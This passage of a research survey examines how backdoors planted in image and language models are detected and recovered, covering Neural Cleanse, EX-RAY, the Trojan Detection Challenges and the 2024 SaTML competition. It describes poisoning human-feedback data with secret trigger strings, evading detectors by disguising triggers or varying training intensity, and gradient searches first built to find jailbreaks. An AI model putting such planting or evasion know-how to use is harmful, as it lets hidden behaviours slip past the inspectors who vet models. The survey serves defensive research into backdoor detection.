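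$$\text{anomaly index}=\frac{|\text{size}-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}.$$

It flags a class if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. For instance, if the median is 100 pixels and the MAD is 10, a class with a 50-pixel pattern has an index of 3.4.

Write $\delta_i$ for the size of the smallest pattern that works for class $i$, and $|T|$ for the size of the planted trigger. The method relies on

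$$\delta_t\le|T|\ll\min_{i\neq t}\delta_i.$$

If the trigger works on every picture, $\delta_t$ can't be larger than $|T|$, but nothing guarantees that $|T|$ is much smaller than the patterns for the other classes. Neural Cleanse assumes that attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice, and that no clean class happens to have a small pattern of its own. It in effect uses the model's other classes as its reference distribution, so the inspector doesn't need any clean models.

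Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. They had poisoned four themselves, using a white square in the corner of the picture as the trigger. The other two came from a different team, whose attack designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2.

The scanner did raise false alarms about individual classes. In a backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it flagged the real target and 23 classes that nobody had attacked. In another with 2,622 classes, it flagged one extra class. Wang and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because the extra classes are easier to attack than the rest. That is a good reason to patch them, but it also means unusually small triggers can occur without anybody planting them.

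The recovered patterns often differed from the planted triggers. In the four models with a white square, the scanner found a similar pattern in the same corner. In the other two, it found an unintended trigger, a much smaller pattern elsewhere in the picture. In one case, this pattern was equivalent to 311 pixels, compared with 3,481 for the planted trigger.

The scanner's limits follow from its assumption that an attacked class has an unusually small pattern. In the traffic-sign model, which uses 32-by-32-pixel images, detection failed once the planted square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels. In the face model with 1,283 classes, detection still worked for triggers covering 39% of the image, because the patterns for that model's clean classes were larger. Detection also failed when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had separate backdoors. The attacked classes still had smaller patterns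 than the others, but there were too many of them to stand out.

### False alarms on a larger scale

Six clean models are too few to measure a false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a quarter of clean models would still flag none of the six about 18% of the time.

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) ran Neural Cleanse on 804 models from the second round of the TrojAI competition. The models classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and the planted triggers were coloured polygons. Neural Cleanse flagged 180 of the 252 backdoored models (71%) and 332 of the 552 clean ones (60%). The difference between these rates, its advantage, was 0.11. Three detectors averaged a similar 0.12 against the Sparse Backdoor attack, even though the polygons were ordinary triggers.

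Neural Cleanse reported one of the clean models as backdoored, and so did ABS, a scanner that first stimulates individual neurons to narrow down the possible target classes. Two of the model's classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre, so a patch resembling one symbol, as small as a planted trigger, was enough to make the model classify one sign as the other.

Changing the size limit doesn't solve the problem. The planted polygons ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a scanner limited to small triggers will miss many of them. When Liu and colleagues set ABS's limit to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

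### Natural counterparts of planted backdoors

Tao and colleagues took 20 types of planted backdoor from the literature and looked for natural counterparts in 56 normally trained models they had downloaded: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse program code. They found at least one natural backdoor in every model.

Tao and colleagues grouped the attacks by the kind of change the trigger makes and by how they measured its size. The three categories for language models are changes to characters, words and sentence structure. The table shows the four categories for images, with average success rates for 20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They accepted a natural trigger only if it made the classifier assign pictures of every class to a single target class and was no larger than its planted counterpart.

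| What limits the change | Natural counterparts and their average success |
|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | Fixed patch, 88%; patch whose place and pattern vary with the picture, 84%; patch whose shape also varies, 58%; half of another picture, over 99% |
| Total change across the picture | Faint encoded message, 96%; slight warping, 32% |
| Largest change to any one pixel | Blended-in image, 86%; reflection, 80%; faint stripes, 69% |
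| Change in visual style | Sunrise colours, 90%; photo filter, 68% |

These are the best results for each network over five or six target classes, so a typical class may be harder to attack. The figure for half of another picture means little, since a picture that is half aeroplane arguably shows an aeroplane. Even without that figure, most of the planted attacks have natural counterparts that work on most pictures.

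Tao and colleagues conclude that warping backdoors, unlike the other kinds, don't occur naturally, because they depend on very specific distortions of lines. If so, a slight warp that worked on nearly every picture would be better evidence of tampering than a patch that did the same. But a better search might still find stronger natural warps.

In the language models, triggers of at most ten words worked over 80% of the time. Adding the word "tomatoes" to positive film reviews made one model rate 90% of them as negative. Both program-code models had triggers of five instructions that worked over 80% of the time.

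Tao and colleagues think the training data are the main cause. They computed triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 classifiers and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most worked over 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, although one that changed the visual style worked only about half the time on some networks. They suspect that all the networks learned the same superficial features from the same pictures. This agrees with Eggen and colleagues' claim that ordinary training creates usable channels. But the experiment varied the networks and not the data, so it is only indirect evidence about the data.

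### Defences built for planted backdoors

Existing scanners found few of these natural backdoors. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53 and a third scanner found 65, all of them patches, while Tao and colleagues' own search found 315. Tao and colleagues consider a larger number better because an attacker could exploit every one of these backdoors. But for an inspector who wants to know whether a supplier cheated, a more thorough search produces more potential false alarms.

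Defences that examine inputs also did badly. One of these, STRIP, blends a suspicious picture with many clean ones. A planted trigger usually keeps producing the payload after blending, so unusually steady predictions suggest that a trigger is present. Tao and colleagues tested STRIP on natural patches that sent every class to one target. It caught more than 80% of the altered pictures in only 3 of 20 ImageNet classifiers, and it failed on every classifier for which they had a natural trigger based on visual style. They argue that natural triggers consist of features the network also uses for ordinary pictures, so blending in ordinary pictures masks them.

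Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean pictures rarely activate and then briefly retrains the network, hardly affected natural backdoors either. Retraining a network on its own natural triggers worked better. When the triggers were patches, retraining cut the success rate of newly computed ones from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy only from 93.1% to 91.0%. But sunrise-coloured triggers still worked 73% of the time.

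Tao and colleagues present these results as weaknesses of the defences. They could also help tell the two kinds of backdoor apart, since a defence that stops planted triggers but not natural ones must be responding to some difference between them. Liu and colleagues observed such a difference when they retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models to ignore the triggers that a scanner had found. The planted backdoors were easier to remove than the natural ones. Retraining increased the average size of the smallest trigger the scanner could find from 19 to 97 pixels in the backdoored models, but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones.

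Ten models are too few to build a test on, and Liu and colleagues say the experiment offers only initial insights. An attacker could also choose a trigger that behaves more like a natural one, such as one built from features that already occur in the training pictures.

### Comparing a trigger with the classes it connects

EX-RAY is designed to separate natural triggers from planted ones. It starts with a trigger, found by another scanner, that makes the model classify pictures of a victim class $V$ as a target class $T$. A natural trigger usually works by adding features of the target. For example, a small patch with the eye and beak of a junco made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. Liu and colleagues therefore test whether the trigger consists of the same features that distinguish $T$ from $V$.

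They choose an inner layer of the network and search for the smallest set of neurons that accounts for the difference between the two classes. Swapping the values of these neurons between a picture of $V$ and a picture of $T$ must make the network assign each picture to the other class. The result is a list $M_1$ that gives each neuron a weight from 0 to 1. The same search on pictures of $V$ with and without the trigger gives a second list, $M_2$. EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural if the lists overlap enough:

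$$\sum_i\min(M_1[i],M_2[i])>\beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i M_1[i],\ \sum_i M_2[i]\Big).$$

If $\beta$ is 0.8 and the lists contain ten and eight neurons, all with weight 1, the trigger counts as natural when the lists share at least seven neurons. EX-RAY also has a back-up check, because the search can find different neurons that have the same effect. It treats the trigger as natural if each list still changes the labels when it replaces the other. A model passes as clean if all its triggers are natural.

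The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can succeed by suppressing features of $V$ without adding any of $T$. In the second TrojAI round, a version that checked only the change from $V$ to $T$ caught 157 of 276 models with polygon triggers. The full method caught 198, with the same 19 false alarms.

The next table shows the results when Liu and colleagues added EX-RAY to ABS. They had set ABS to accept large triggers so that it would miss few backdoors but raise many false alarms. The advantages are calculated from the counts in their paper.

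| TrojAI round and trigger | Backdoored models flagged, before → after | Clean models flagged, before → after | Advantage, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 92% → 72% | 39% → 3% | 0.53 → 0.68 |
| Round 2, photo filter | 94% → 74% | 53% → 6% | 0.41 → 0.68 |
| Round 3, polygon | 93% → 79% | 41% → 9% | 0.52 → 0.70 |
| Round 3, photo filter | 85% → 59% | 66% → 8% | 0.18 → 0.51 |
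| Round 4, polygon | 96% → 73% | 70% → 11% | 0.25 → 0.63 |
| Round 4, photo filter | 92% → 67% | 75% → 9% | 0.17 → 0.58 |

EX-RAY removed most of the false alarms, but also dismissed between 15% and 30% of the backdoored models that ABS had caught. This trade-off is worthwhile when backdoors are rare. If 1 model in 100 were backdoored, the chance that a model flagged in the first row had a backdoor would rise from 2.3% to 17% with EX-RAY. Neural Cleanse's advantage also rose from 0.11 to 0.37, though it then caught only half of the backdoored models.

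These results are good evidence that planted and natural triggers tend to differ inside the network, at least for the kinds of trigger that TrojAI used. Liu and colleagues also describe two failures. In one clean model, the victim and target classes were so alike that an arbitrary small disturbance could turn one into the other. The disturbance didn't resemble the features that distinguish the classes, so EX-RAY classified it as a planted trigger. In a backdoored model, the two classes differed mainly in having a red or a white border, and the attacker's trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified it as natural.

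That attacker was lucky, but another could do the same on purpose. Liu and colleagues trained a model so that pictures with the trigger produced much the same internal activity as real pictures of the target class, then compared it with 20 clean models. At moderate strengths of this disguise, the scanner still caught the backdoored model but also flagged 20% of the clean ones. At the highest strength that left the model usable, it flagged 65% of the clean ones. The clean models hadn't changed, so catching the disguised backdoor presumably required a looser threshold. The disguise also lowered the backdoored model's accuracy from 89% to 82%.

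### Detectors trained on labelled models

An inspector can train a detector on examples of clean and backdoored models instead of specifying what a planted trigger looks like. A 2022 competition showed how well this can work. Its detection track used 3,000 image classifiers, half of them backdoored (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*). The organisers made the backdoors harder to find by keeping the altered networks similar to clean ones.

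Each detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. Neural Cleanse scored 73.7%, and two other existing detectors scored about 63%. The three best entries scored between 99.5% and 99.98%. The winning team computed simple statistics of the weights in each layer and trained a standard statistical model on them, without looking for a trigger.

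In the evasion track, entrants built backdoored networks for recognising digits and tried to fool three existing detectors. The best detector scored 94.1% against standard backdoors, but only 49.3% to 54.2% against the winning entries. The scoring was slightly flawed because it rewarded entrants for pushing detectors' scores below 50%, even though an inspector could reverse the verdicts of a detector that is usually wrong. Mazeika and colleagues say the winners beat the standard attacks even after allowing for this.

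For the final round, the organisers used one of the top three evasion methods to produce 1,000 new networks, half of them backdoored. Existing detectors scored between 49.0% and 60.3%, while two teams scored 100%.

The organisers conclude that a backdoor which evades existing detectors may not evade new ones, as certainly happened here. But the teams had labelled examples of models made by the same method they had to detect, which an inspector facing an unknown attacker would not have. The organisers also created the backdoors in the detection track by training clean networks further. The clean examples apparently didn't receive this extra training, so a detector based on the weights might have recognised traces of it and not the backdoor.

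In a separate track, the best entry predicted the backdoor's target class correctly for 98.6% of networks. Recovering the trigger was much harder. In another track, the best reconstructions of its location and shape had an average overlap of only 28.4% with the real trigger. A follow-up competition in 2023 included a similar task for language models.

### Changing how thoroughly a model learns the backdoor

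In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors still work when an attacker doesn't plant the backdoor in the usual way. They trained RoBERTa-base, a fairly small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, or to recognise hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

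For each combination, they planted the backdoor using three intensities of training. Moderate training used typical settings. Aggressive training made larger adjustments to the weights and continued for much longer. Conservative training used fewer poisoned examples and smaller adjustments, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked well enough. All the models were 91% to 95% accurate on ordinary text, so an accuracy test wouldn't have distinguished them.

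The study covered three detectors. Piccolo and DBS use trigger inversion. The Meta Classifier uses the winning method from the 2022 competition. Its training examples were 100 models, half of them backdoored, which the researchers had trained with typical settings.

All three had done fairly well on 140 models from a later TrojAI round:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Advantage |
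|---|---|---|---|
| Piccolo | 81% | 4% | 0.77 |
| DBS | 69% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Meta Classifier | 69% | 0% | 0.69 |

Across two datasets, three triggers and three detectors, aggressive and conservative training both made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of 18 comparisons. In the most extreme case, on the hate-speech models, the Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. A detector that flags no backdoored models can't have a positive advantage, however few clean models it flags. Piccolo detected almost none of the backdoors planted with moderate training in the film-review models, so its detection rate there could hardly fall.

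Yan and colleagues explain the failures by the loss at the planted trigger. In models with a sentence trigger, this loss was about 0.6 after moderate training and 5.0 after conservative training. Trigger inversion might still find the trigger in a conservatively trained model, but the high loss would make it look too weak to be planted.

Aggressive training causes a different problem for the search: the model responds to the exact trigger and very little to similar phrases, so there is no signal that the search is getting close. Aggressive training also moves the weights much further from those of a clean model than in any of the Meta Classifier's examples. These larger changes were not easier to detect, because the Meta Classifier had learned what typical backdoored models look like, and the aggressively trained models resembled neither those nor clean models.

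The attack loses little effectiveness when the attacker changes the intensity. Aggressively planted triggers worked on every input in five of the six combinations of dataset and trigger, and conservatively planted ones worked between 74% and 91% of the time.

The study covers only one architecture and simple classification tasks, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in current language models. Yan and colleagues suggest training detectors on models with a wider range of intensities. This would probably help with the variations they tested, but an attacker could look for others.

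### What benchmark accuracy measures

Most published tests cover a narrow range of attacks. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences published between 2018 and 2025. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. The newest of the five most common attacks dated from 2021. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it.

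Most papers didn't discuss what the defence does to a clean model. Abad and colleagues checked this for 13 defences on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Two of them reduced the accuracy of clean models to 3.6% and 12.6%. It is therefore not always safe to apply a backdoor-removal defence without first detecting a backdoor.

They also ran Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors on poisoned models. The detectors caught simple patch backdoors but missed those planted by Narcissus, an attack in which the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. This confirms that detection depends on the attack. As they describe it, the experiment used only poisoned models, so it gives no false-alarm rates.

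A benchmark's detection rate is an average over the planting methods that its designers included:

$$\text{detection rate}=\sum_a p_a r_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of backdoored models made by method $a$, and $r_a$ is the share of those that the scanner catches. If a scanner always catches the method behind 95% of the models and never catches the method behind the other 5%, it scores 95%. An attacker who knows this will use the second method every time, and the scanner will catch nothing.

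A high score therefore shows that a scanner can recognise the benchmark's planting methods, but not that it can recognise planting in general. To test the general ability, researchers would need planting methods that the scanner's designers had never seen, and clean models that had gone through the same training steps as the backdoored ones but without a trigger. Wang and colleagues trained such clean models, with the same settings, for the four models they poisoned themselves. In the 2022 competition, a similar check would have meant training the clean networks further on harmless data and seeing whether the winning detectors still passed them as clean.

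## Competitions to recover planted triggers in language models

Competitions in 2023 and 2024 tested whether a working trigger found in a language model is the one that was planted, using models whose planted triggers the organisers knew. Entrants knew from the start that the models had backdoors and what the backdoors did, so the results are about recovering triggers, not detecting tampering.

The 2023 and 2024 results seem to conflict. In 2023, the leading teams could produce nearly every payload but could not identify the planted triggers. In 2024, one team recovered a planted trigger exactly and another recovered one almost exactly. Entrants that year rarely found anything that worked better than the planted triggers.

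### Searching one token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token inputs, too many to try them all. Many entrants used greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Zou and colleagues had introduced that year to find jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The search starts with an arbitrary string and measures the loss, which falls as the payload becomes more likely. The gradient of the loss gives a rough estimate of how much each possible token replacement would help. The search shortlists the most promising replacements at every position, runs the model on a random sample of them to measure the exact loss for each, and makes the single best swap. It repeats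 this until the payload appears or time runs out.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), who describe their entry in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, changed the loss. The usual version adds up the losses of the payload's tokens and gives them equal weight. But a model that always writes the most likely next token will produce the payload only if every one of its tokens is the most likely choice, so one bad token can ruin it. They therefore concentrated on the worst token, using a smoothed maximum. If $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ are the losses of the payload's $n$ tokens, it can be written as

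$$\frac{1}{\omega}\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\omega \ell_i}\right),$$

where a larger $\omega$ gives the worst token more weight. For a payload with three tokens at a loss of 0.1 and one at 2.0, the ordinary average is 0.58. With $\omega=5$ the smoothed maximum is 1.72, nearly all of it due to the last token. They also tuned the search's settings, which cut the average time to force a payload from 120 seconds to 17 on one graphics processor.

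### A thousand triggers for a hundred payloads

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge used two sizes of the open language model Pythia, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The organisers fine-tuned each to respond to 1,000 triggers with 100 payloads, ten triggers for each payload. In one pair, an innocent sentence about investing made the model write a command that tampers with a standard system program.

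Entrants received the weights from before and after the fine-tuning, the full list of payloads, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 payloads and could submit 20 guesses per payload.

The organisers scored the guesses in two ways. The elicitation score, officially the reverse-engineering attack success rate or REASR, measures how closely the model's output matches the payload when the input is a submitted trigger. Recall measures how closely the guesses resemble the planted triggers. Both use BLEU, a measure of how many short sequences of words two texts share, which runs from 0 to 1. If $Y$ is the set of planted triggers for a payload and $X$ the set of guesses, then

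$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\max_{x\in X}\text{BLEU}(x,y).$$

Each planted trigger is thus compared with the guess most like it. The final ranking used the average of the two scores.

Straznickas and colleagues won the track for the smaller model and came second with the larger. Their elicitation scores were 97% and 98%. They had measured 100% on their own machines, but small rounding differences then lost them a few payloads. No team had a recall above 17%. Random inputs score about 14% to 16% because they share some tokens with the planted triggers, so the best guesses revealed practically nothing about what the organisers had planted.

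In the results Maloyan and colleagues list, better searching improved elicitation far more than recall. The published version of GCG scored 6.8% on elicitation and 10.9% on recall, while the winning team's version scored 98.7% and 16.7%. Another search method scored 35.8% on elicitation but only 7.7% on recall.

Many different inputs can produce the same text, so the payload alone may not determine which one was planted. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese and colleagues note that trigger inversion can be difficult when several triggers share one target, as they did here. More detailed output can narrow the possibilities. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) describes a search that recovered some backdoor triggers when it had the model's logits, the raw scores for every possible next token. Logits differ between inputs even when the final text is the same, but an inspector would have them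 for a triggered input only if somebody had recorded them when the attacker used it.

*CLAS 2024*, a NeurIPS competition held the following year, set a similar task with a code-writing model. According to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), entrants again knew the payloads and received separate scores for recall and elicitation, and triggers were limited to ten tokens. VIPL (2025), the winning team's research group, reports an elicitation score 12.1% above the runner-up's. A lead in elicitation alone is weak evidence about recovery, because the two scores were barely related in 2023.

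### How tightly a trigger is planted

Straznickas and colleagues proposed two measures of what they call the tightness of a planted backdoor. The first, which requires knowing the planted trigger, is how much the loss improves when a search starts from it. A tightly planted trigger should be a local optimum, which means that no small change to it works better. The second, which doesn't require knowing the trigger, is how often searches from random strings reach the payload, or how long they take. In a tightly planted model, the payload should be hard to reach from anywhere except the trigger.

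The competition used different models in its development phase and its final test phase. In the smaller development model, only 5.5% of the planted triggers were local optima, meaning that GCG made no change when started from them. In the test-phase model, the figure was 33%. Fifty search steps reduced the loss at the planted triggers by about 70% in the development model and 30% in the test model. For a planted trigger with a loss of 2.0, which corresponds to a 14% probability of producing the payload, a 70% reduction would raise the probability to 55%, and a 30% reduction would raise it to 25%.

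Even 33% may be too high, because GCG tests only a sample of the possible changes. A ten-token trigger has about 500,000 neighbours that differ in one token, and each step tests a few hundred of them. A trigger that GCG left unchanged could therefore still have had a better neighbour.

The organisers had tried to prevent this. In the notice *TDC 2023 Update*, Mazeika (2023) told entrants that the test-phase models had been trained to have "fewer negative examples", and that elicitation scores might fall as a result. The phrase presumably refers to strings that produce a payload without being planted triggers. Straznickas and colleagues describe this as a form of adversarial training, in which the developer finds strings that fool the model and trains it not to respond to them. They also found the payloads harder to reach from random starting points in the test phase, so the models had become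 more resistant by both measures. But the test phase also introduced new triggers and payloads, so adversarial training may not account for the whole change.

The first measure has a practical drawback for an inspector. A search normally stops when it can't find an improvement, so the unintended triggers it returns will tend to be local optima too. An inspector who kept only local optima would also have discarded about two thirds of the planted triggers in the test model and nearly all of those in the development model.

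Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives, hoping one would favour planted triggers, but none did. Starting from planted triggers in the development model, their searches easily found strings that scored better. In the test phase, the searches took more steps but still found better-scoring strings.

### Triggers that lead to one another

During the test phase, Straznickas and colleagues noticed that a planted trigger for one payload was a good starting point when searching for a trigger for another, even when the payloads were unrelated. The search often took far fewer steps than it did from random tokens or ordinary text, and sometimes only one to three. They suggest that the fine-tuning may have created a smooth path between the backdoors inside the model, though they didn't test this.

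Another entrant, Suri, describes the same effect in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*. When Suri searched for triggers for one payload, the model kept producing other payloads. Starting each search from a known trigger raised Suri's combined score from about 20 to 30. Using every newly found trigger as a starting point for later searches was one of the changes that eventually raised it to 56.

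Straznickas and colleagues think that some unintended triggers may already have existed in the original Pythia models, but that many are side effects of planting the intended ones. If they are right, a side-effect trigger would be evidence of tampering rather than an ordinary weakness, even though the attacker didn't choose it and it reveals nothing about the planted string. An inspector without a list of payloads might also notice the same odd commands turning up in unrelated searches.

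Whether that would work as a test depends on how clean models behave. Entrants had the weights of the original model, which has no planted triggers. Running the same searches on it would show how often the searches reach these payloads anyway, and whether a trigger for one payload still helps with another.

### Five models with one trigger each

The 2024 competition, held at the SaTML conference on machine-learning security, involved a broader kind of backdoor (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). The researchers took five copies of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train each to refuse harmful requests. People compare pairs of answers, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. To plant the backdoors, the researchers imitated a dishonest annotator who adds a secret string to harmful questions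 and marks the harmful answer as the better one. They poisoned 25% of the data this way, with a different string for each model.

For each model, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the model's answers as harmful as possible when appended to any question. A separate reward model, trained on the same data without the poison, graded the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The scoring did not consider whether the string resembled the planted one.

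The competition received 12 valid submissions. The total score over the five models was +12.0 without any added string and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best team scored −33.4 and the second-best team scored −29.7. The table gives average scores on the private test questions.

| Model | Planted trigger | Score of planted trigger | Best submitted score | Score without a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
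| 1 | CalatheaOrnata | −12.02 | −6.98 | 2.74 |
| 2 | A string of digits and symbols | −7.14 | −6.97 | 2.50 |
| 3 | SpyL4bb | −5.88 | −5.65 | 1.86 |
| 4 | ILoveAppleJuice | −5.18 | −7.09 | 3.18 |
| 5 | GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −7.52 | −7.33 | 1.77 |

Rando and colleagues conclude that planted backdoors are a "strong upperbound" for undesired behaviour, since only one submission beat a planted trigger. Their detailed results show a second, another team's string for the fourth model, which scored −6.02. The planted triggers lead in total score only because of the first model. Over the other four combined, the best team's strings did slightly better, scoring −26.4 to the planted triggers' −25.7.

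### What sibling models revealed

The two leading teams recovered planted tokens by comparing the models. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token. All five models started from the same base model, so their embeddings were identical at first. The tokens in a planted trigger appeared unusually often in one model's training data, so both teams guessed that training had changed those tokens' embeddings more in that model than in the other four.

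The winning team, TML, computed the distance between each token's embeddings in every pair of models. For each model, it kept the tokens that were among the 1,000 most changed in all four comparisons. This reduced a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models. Sixty-two candidates give about 900 million strings of five tokens, compared with $3\times10^{22}$ for the full vocabulary, so a random search with the reward model's help became feasible. Several of the results overlap with the planted strings; for example, the team submitted "broL4bbIll" for "SpyL4bb".

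Krystof Mitka, who came second, used similar distances. For the fifth model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" completed the phrase. The submission was correct except for the exclamation mark. For the fourth model, Mitka recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly.

These recoveries required sibling models with different planted triggers, which an inspector would rarely have, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge. The siblings provided a reference distribution for how far each token's embedding moves when it isn't part of the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) instead uses clean fine-tuned models as the reference to recover trigger words from weights alone.

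TML used a different method to find the −7.09 string for the fourth model, searching with gradients for tokens that made a refusal less likely. This was possible because the first and fourth models often refused harmful questions in nearly the same words. The string shared no token with the planted one. It may be a side effect of the poisoning or a natural weakness of models trained in this way. Testing it on the four sibling models would help distinguish these explanations, because a natural weakness would be more likely to affect them too.

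### Are planted triggers unusually strong?

A reliable difference in strength would help even an inspector who didn't know the planted trigger. They could search for the strongest trigger in a suspect model and compare it with the strongest ones in clean models. Whether the evidence so far shows such a difference depends on how strength is defined.

Planted triggers often have a low loss, but not low enough to stand out from other strings. Suri noticed that the planted pairs supplied by the organisers had extremely low perplexity, a measure that rises and falls with loss. Submitting the lowest-perplexity triggers raised recall from about 13% to 16%, which is still within the range of chance. Searches that started from planted triggers kept finding strings with a lower loss, which explains why this didn't work better.

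Smaller experiments gave similar results. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) ranks single tokens by a similar loss in five poisoned models whose planted phrase was "Tell me seriously". The token "seriously" was among the top five in every model but never came first. In several models, "honest" or "relief" ranked higher, which suggests that the models had also learned to respond to related words.

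Low loss can still help a method recover triggers when they are short. *CSO-LLM* (2026) proposes a different search objective that recovers planted triggers more often than earlier methods. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tests this objective on four language models with up to 12 billion parameters. The objective recovered the trigger "Tell me seriously" in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset, while an older objective recovered it in 7 to 19. Both recovered a one-token trigger every time. The triggers in the 2023 challenge had 5 to 40 tokens, and each model contained a thousand of them, so the failure there doesn't mean that recovering triggers from a payload is generally impossible.

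If strength is measured by how often a trigger works, the planted trigger is usually near the top. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) report in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, that gradient search never recovered the planted trigger, while ranking about 24,000 tokens by success rate recovered it wherever the backdoor was effective. Their companion post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, adds that many other tokens also worked in the poisoned models. In one, Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger was only near the middle of the ranking.

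None of this directly tests Khaddaj and colleagues' strongest-feature assumption, which is about how much one more training example helps, not how well a trigger works in the finished model.

### Are they unusually robust?

In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the planted triggers from the 2024 competition are harder to disrupt than strings that contestants had submitted. They altered both in two ways. Large changes added a harmless instruction such as "Be concise" after the string, and small changes altered capital letters or inserted a punctuation mark. They then measured the percentage change in the harmfulness score.

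| Model | Planted, large changes | Planted, small changes | Others, large changes | Others, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 4% | 136% | 44% |
| 2 | 5% | 2% | 28% | 6% |
| 3 | 27% | 9% | 78% | 29% |
| 4 | 73% | 16% | 141% | 56% |
| 5 | 24% | 25% | 54% | 42% |

In every model, the planted trigger's score varied less than the other strings' scores did on average, under both large and small changes. The method would rank a random planted trigger as more stable than a random other string 90% of the time with large changes and 84% with small ones. This is the best evidence from either competition that planted triggers have a recognisable property of their own.

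The evidence is limited because there were only five planted triggers. No single cut-off for large changes would work for all the models, since the planted trigger's score changed by 73% in the fourth model, while the average submitted string's score changed by only 28% in the second. Percentages also make changes in strong triggers' scores look smaller, because a shift of 3 points is 25% of a score of −12 but 50% of a score of −6. The planted triggers were the strongest in four of the five models. A fairer test would compare planted triggers with other strings that scored equally well.

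Bhasin and colleagues also interpret large changes in the opposite way. When they look for backdoors in language models from the TrojAI programme, which produce one fixed sentence in response to a trigger, they treat a candidate as planted if the added instruction greatly alters the output. They reason that extra text may stop a trigger from working but would have little effect on the answer to an ordinary prompt. In the competition models, however, the planted triggers were the more stable strings. Those models had learned to respond to their trigger after thousands of different questions, which may have made the response less dependent on the surrounding text. An inspector who didn't know which kind of backdoor to expect therefore wouldn't know whether a large change or a small one was suspicious.

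In both cases, the comparison strings matter as much as the triggers. On 12 TrojAI test models, half of them clean, one version of the full method perfectly separated the clean models from the backdoored ones. Another version, which searched more thoroughly, produced a strong false alarm because a harmless sequence was both highly probable and stable under small changes. Bhasin and colleagues attribute most such sequences to ordinary training.

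### Why the two competitions came out differently

The competitions differed in so many ways that their results can't be attributed to any one of them.

| | 2023 challenge | 2024 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in each model | 1,000 triggers for 100 exact payloads | One trigger that makes any harmful question work |
| Planting | Fine-tuning by an undisclosed method | 25% of the human-feedback data poisoned |
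| Adversarial training against unintended triggers | Yes, and more of it in the test phase | None reported |
| Useful clues | The original model, all payloads, 200 known triggers | Four sibling models and a reward model |
| What counted | Producing the payload and matching the planted string | Harmfulness only |

A trigger in the 2023 competition had to produce one fixed string, which many inputs may be able to do. A universal trigger in the 2024 competition had to overcome the model's refusals on thousands of different questions, which fewer inputs can do. Once a 2023 model had written the payload, a better trigger could only make that output more certain, whereas a better 2024 trigger could keep making the answers more harmful. "Better than the planted trigger" therefore meant a lower loss in 2023 and a lower average reward in 2024.

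Rando and colleagues chose a poisoning rate of 25% to ensure strong backdoors, and mention earlier work in which 5% was enough for the attack. With less poison, the planted triggers might have been easier to beat, and their tokens' embeddings would probably have moved less. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, gentler training left the planted trigger with a much higher loss, which also suggests that the attacker partly chooses how strong the backdoor is.

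Adversarial training should favour the planted trigger by removing other triggers that produce the same behaviour. The 2023 models had this training, yet it was still easy to find triggers that worked better than the planted ones. The report on the 2024 models doesn't mention adversarial training. So this difference can't explain why planted triggers did better in 2024, and it probably made the contrast between the two years smaller.

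Search effort was greater in 2023 than in 2024, at least in the number of people. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 registered participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger, although Suri counts only 26 and 16 entries on the final leaderboards. In 2024 there were 12 submissions, about five of which achieved little or nothing.

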